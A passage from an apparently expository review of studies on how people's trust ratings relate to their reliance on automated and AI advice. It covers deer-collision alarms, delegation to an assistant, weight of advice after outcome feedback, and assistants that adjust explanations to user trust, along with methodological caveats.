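In Sanchez's experiment, people who trusted the system more checked it slightly less (a correlation of −0.24). Checking was also correlated with estimated reliability, at −0.13, but this could easily be due to chance. During alarms, however, people who trusted the system more checked it slightly more (0.20). This is probably because people whose system gave false alarms trusted it more than people whose system missed deer, but had learned to check its alarms. An overall trust rating can't show that their behaviour depended on what the system was doing at the time.

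Single errors rarely caused a visible change in checking. Sanchez compared how many people checked just before and just after each error and found no consistent increase. The partial exception was a first error after 30 minutes without errors. Among the younger adults, 3 more people out of 10 then checked during alarms in the false-alarm group, and 5 more out of 10 in the missed-deer group.

The farmers checked alarms more often than non-farmers did, although their ratings were no lower. Sanchez suggests that they may have taken any error as a sign of permanent damage, or that they were more aware of the consequences of a collision. The second explanation fits the ratings better, since people who thought the system was permanently damaged should have given it a lower reliability estimate.

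A change in users' beliefs about a system should affect their behaviour most when they are close to changing their minds about whether to use it. Biswas and colleagues' experiment paid a bonus for good performance, so participants should have handed a question to the assistant whenever they thought it was more likely to be right than they were. Suppose two participants both think the assistant is right 80% of the time, with a prior strength of 10, and one failure lowers both estimates to 73%. A participant who expects to be right 75% of the time without the assistant should now stop handing over questions, while one who expects to be right 60% of the time should continue.

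Participants handed over more questions when they had just reported a higher belief in the assistant's accuracy. Biswas and colleagues write in their abstract that higher self-confidence lowered delegation when beliefs were held constant, as the comparison above would predict, but in their introduction that it no longer predicted delegation once they took beliefs into account. Their main model compares different people as well as the same person over time, so some of the link between belief and delegation may come from optimists who both rate the assistant highly and use it a lot.

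The choices can also help show whether people learned from an outcome without changing their ratings. If they did, the outcome should help to predict their next choice even after accounting for their reported belief. Biswas and colleagues included a test of this kind and conclude that people relied on the assistant mainly according to their stated beliefs, not its objective performance. That makes it less likely that people were learning much more than they reported.

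### When following the advice made things worse

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) measured how people behaved after seeing that relying on an AI model had led them to a wrong answer. In two experiments, 1,511 people estimated how likely couples from a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They judged 12 couples without help, then the same couples again with predictions from a model that was right about 79% of the time. After each second judgement, some participants learned the actual outcome.

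Ahn and colleagues measured trust by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice as a share of the distance between their first answer and the advice. The weight can fall below 0 or above 1. Someone who starts at 40%, sees a prediction of 60% and ends at 70% has a weight of 1.5, which the researchers call overshooting. If the same person ends at 30%, the weight is −0.5, which they call contradicting the AI. They left out cases where the first answer was within 15 points of the advice, because participants could only answer in steps of 5 points and small moves would have produced erratic weights.

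Learning the outcomes raised the average weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations of how the model worked had a smaller effect that did not hold up consistently. But the higher average hid movement in both directions:

| | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overshot the advice | 8.5% | 21.3% |
| Moved away from the advice | 3.2% | 6.6% |

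People's use of the advice increased much more than their accuracy improved. Outcome feedback reduced their errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and had no clear effect in the second. The researchers count overshooting as too much trust, and very large overshoots did make predictions worse. But moderate overshooting can be sensible. A user who has noticed that couples rated at 70% nearly always meet again should answer higher than 70%.

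When people followed the AI's advice and it turned out worse than their own first answer, they trusted the AI significantly less on later couples and often moved their answers away from its predictions. This seems to be strong evidence of overreaction. Someone who has lost all faith in an adviser should ignore it, giving its advice a weight of 0. Moving away makes sense only if the advice tends to point in the wrong direction, and this model was usually right.

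However, people whose first answer beat the model's had also learned something about their own ability, and they may have been better judges than other participants. Feedback also taught people about couples in general. Most couples in the full dataset did not match, so someone who learned this might lower a prediction even when the model's was higher. That would count as contradicting the AI even if their opinion of it hadn't changed. Ahn and colleagues found this pattern in an exploratory analysis and didn't randomly assign who would be hurt by following the advice.

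### Correcting reliance when trust is very high or very low

If trust affects reliance, an assistant might prevent some bad decisions by responding to a user's latest trust rating. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from their symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

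The analysis covered cases where the participant and the AI initially disagreed. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Across the experiments, the correlation between a trust rating and how often people who gave that rating switched to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. Correlations between group averages like these are usually much stronger than the link between one person's rating and their next choice.

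Srinivasan and Thomason describe very high and very low trust as a cognitive bias. But anyone who accepts advice more often will accept more wrong advice and reject less correct advice, even if their judgement is no worse. Someone who follows 70% of the AI's suggestions at random accepts 70% of the wrong ones and rejects 30% of the right ones, so the two error rates add up to 100%. The total is also 100% for someone who follows 20% at random. It falls below 100% only if people can tell good advice from bad to some extent, so a fall in the total reflects more than a change in how often they follow the AI.

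The researchers tried several ways to improve these decisions. The effects below are relative to an assistant that never changed its behaviour, and cover only moments when trust was in the relevant range.

| User's trust | What the assistant did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Argued for its answer in three or four sentences | Rejection of correct advice fell by 13–31%, and accuracy rose by 10–19% |
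| Below 5 | Displayed a message for 10 seconds saying that it was thinking | No clear improvement |
| Above 8 | Gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong | Acceptance of wrong advice fell by 10–23%, and accuracy rose by 8–20% |
| Above 8 | Made the user wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice | Total error rate fell, and accuracy rose |

The first and third methods also lowered the sum of the two error rates, by 9–38% and 19–36%, so they seem to have helped people judge the advice. Giving the explanations every time worked less well. Supporting arguments made doctors less accurate when they appeared with every case, perhaps because doctors then saw more persuasive arguments for wrong diagnoses.

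The method also worked with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on the science questions. When trust was below 5 or above 8, accuracy was 58.4% with the ordinary assistant and 67.8% with the one that adapted to trust. The two error rates combined fell from 83.5% to 68.2%. Each group had 30 people.

An explanation can change a user's later trust, and so change which moments count as low or high trust. The groups compared at those moments may therefore have contained different mixtures of people, which makes the comparisons less secure. The trends were similar when the researchers averaged each person's results first, but most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough relevant decisions. People who saw a supporting argument also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Nobody with low trust had to wait after seeing the advice without an argument, so some of the benefit may have come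 from having time to think.

The thresholds also take no account of how much trust the AI deserves. A rating of 4 out of 10 might be fair for an assistant that was right 64% of the time and overstated its confidence, as one version did. With the version that stated its confidence accurately, users had a better guide than their overall trust. On a two-option science question, someone who is usually right 67% of the time should switch to the AI's answer when its confidence is above 67% and otherwise keep their own. (This assumes that their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's and that they have no particular reason to feel sure or unsure.)

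An everyday assistant would also need an estimate of how much its user trusts it. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, the record of right and wrong answers was a poor substitute for asking the user. They estimated trust with methods such as the AI's accuracy over the last five problems or a running score that gave recent outcomes more weight. The best method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with users' trust ratings, and none of the methods was good at detecting very high or very low trust.

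### What a study loses by using only one measure

The farmers in Sanchez's study gave similar ratings to other participants but were more careful when an alarm sounded. A study that collected only ratings would have missed this difference. It would also miss that some users lower their rating but keep using the system as before because it is still their best option.

A study that measured only behaviour could be just as misleading about when trust was lost. The user who puts the assistant's chances of being right at 80%, with a prior strength of 10, and their own at 60% should lower their belief in the assistant to 73%, 67%, 62% and 57% over four successive failures. They should keep handing over questions after the first three failures and stop after the fourth. Someone who saw only their choices would conclude that the fourth failure caused all the loss of trust, although it lowered their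 belief the least. The user could also have stopped because they grew more confident in their own ability, even if the assistant had never failed.

Studies may be able to measure both trust and behaviour without the trust question changing behaviour much. Srinivasan and Thomason ran one version of the science task without the trust question, and people switched to the AI's answer in 49.9% of disagreements, compared with 48.6% when they had to rate their trust after every problem.
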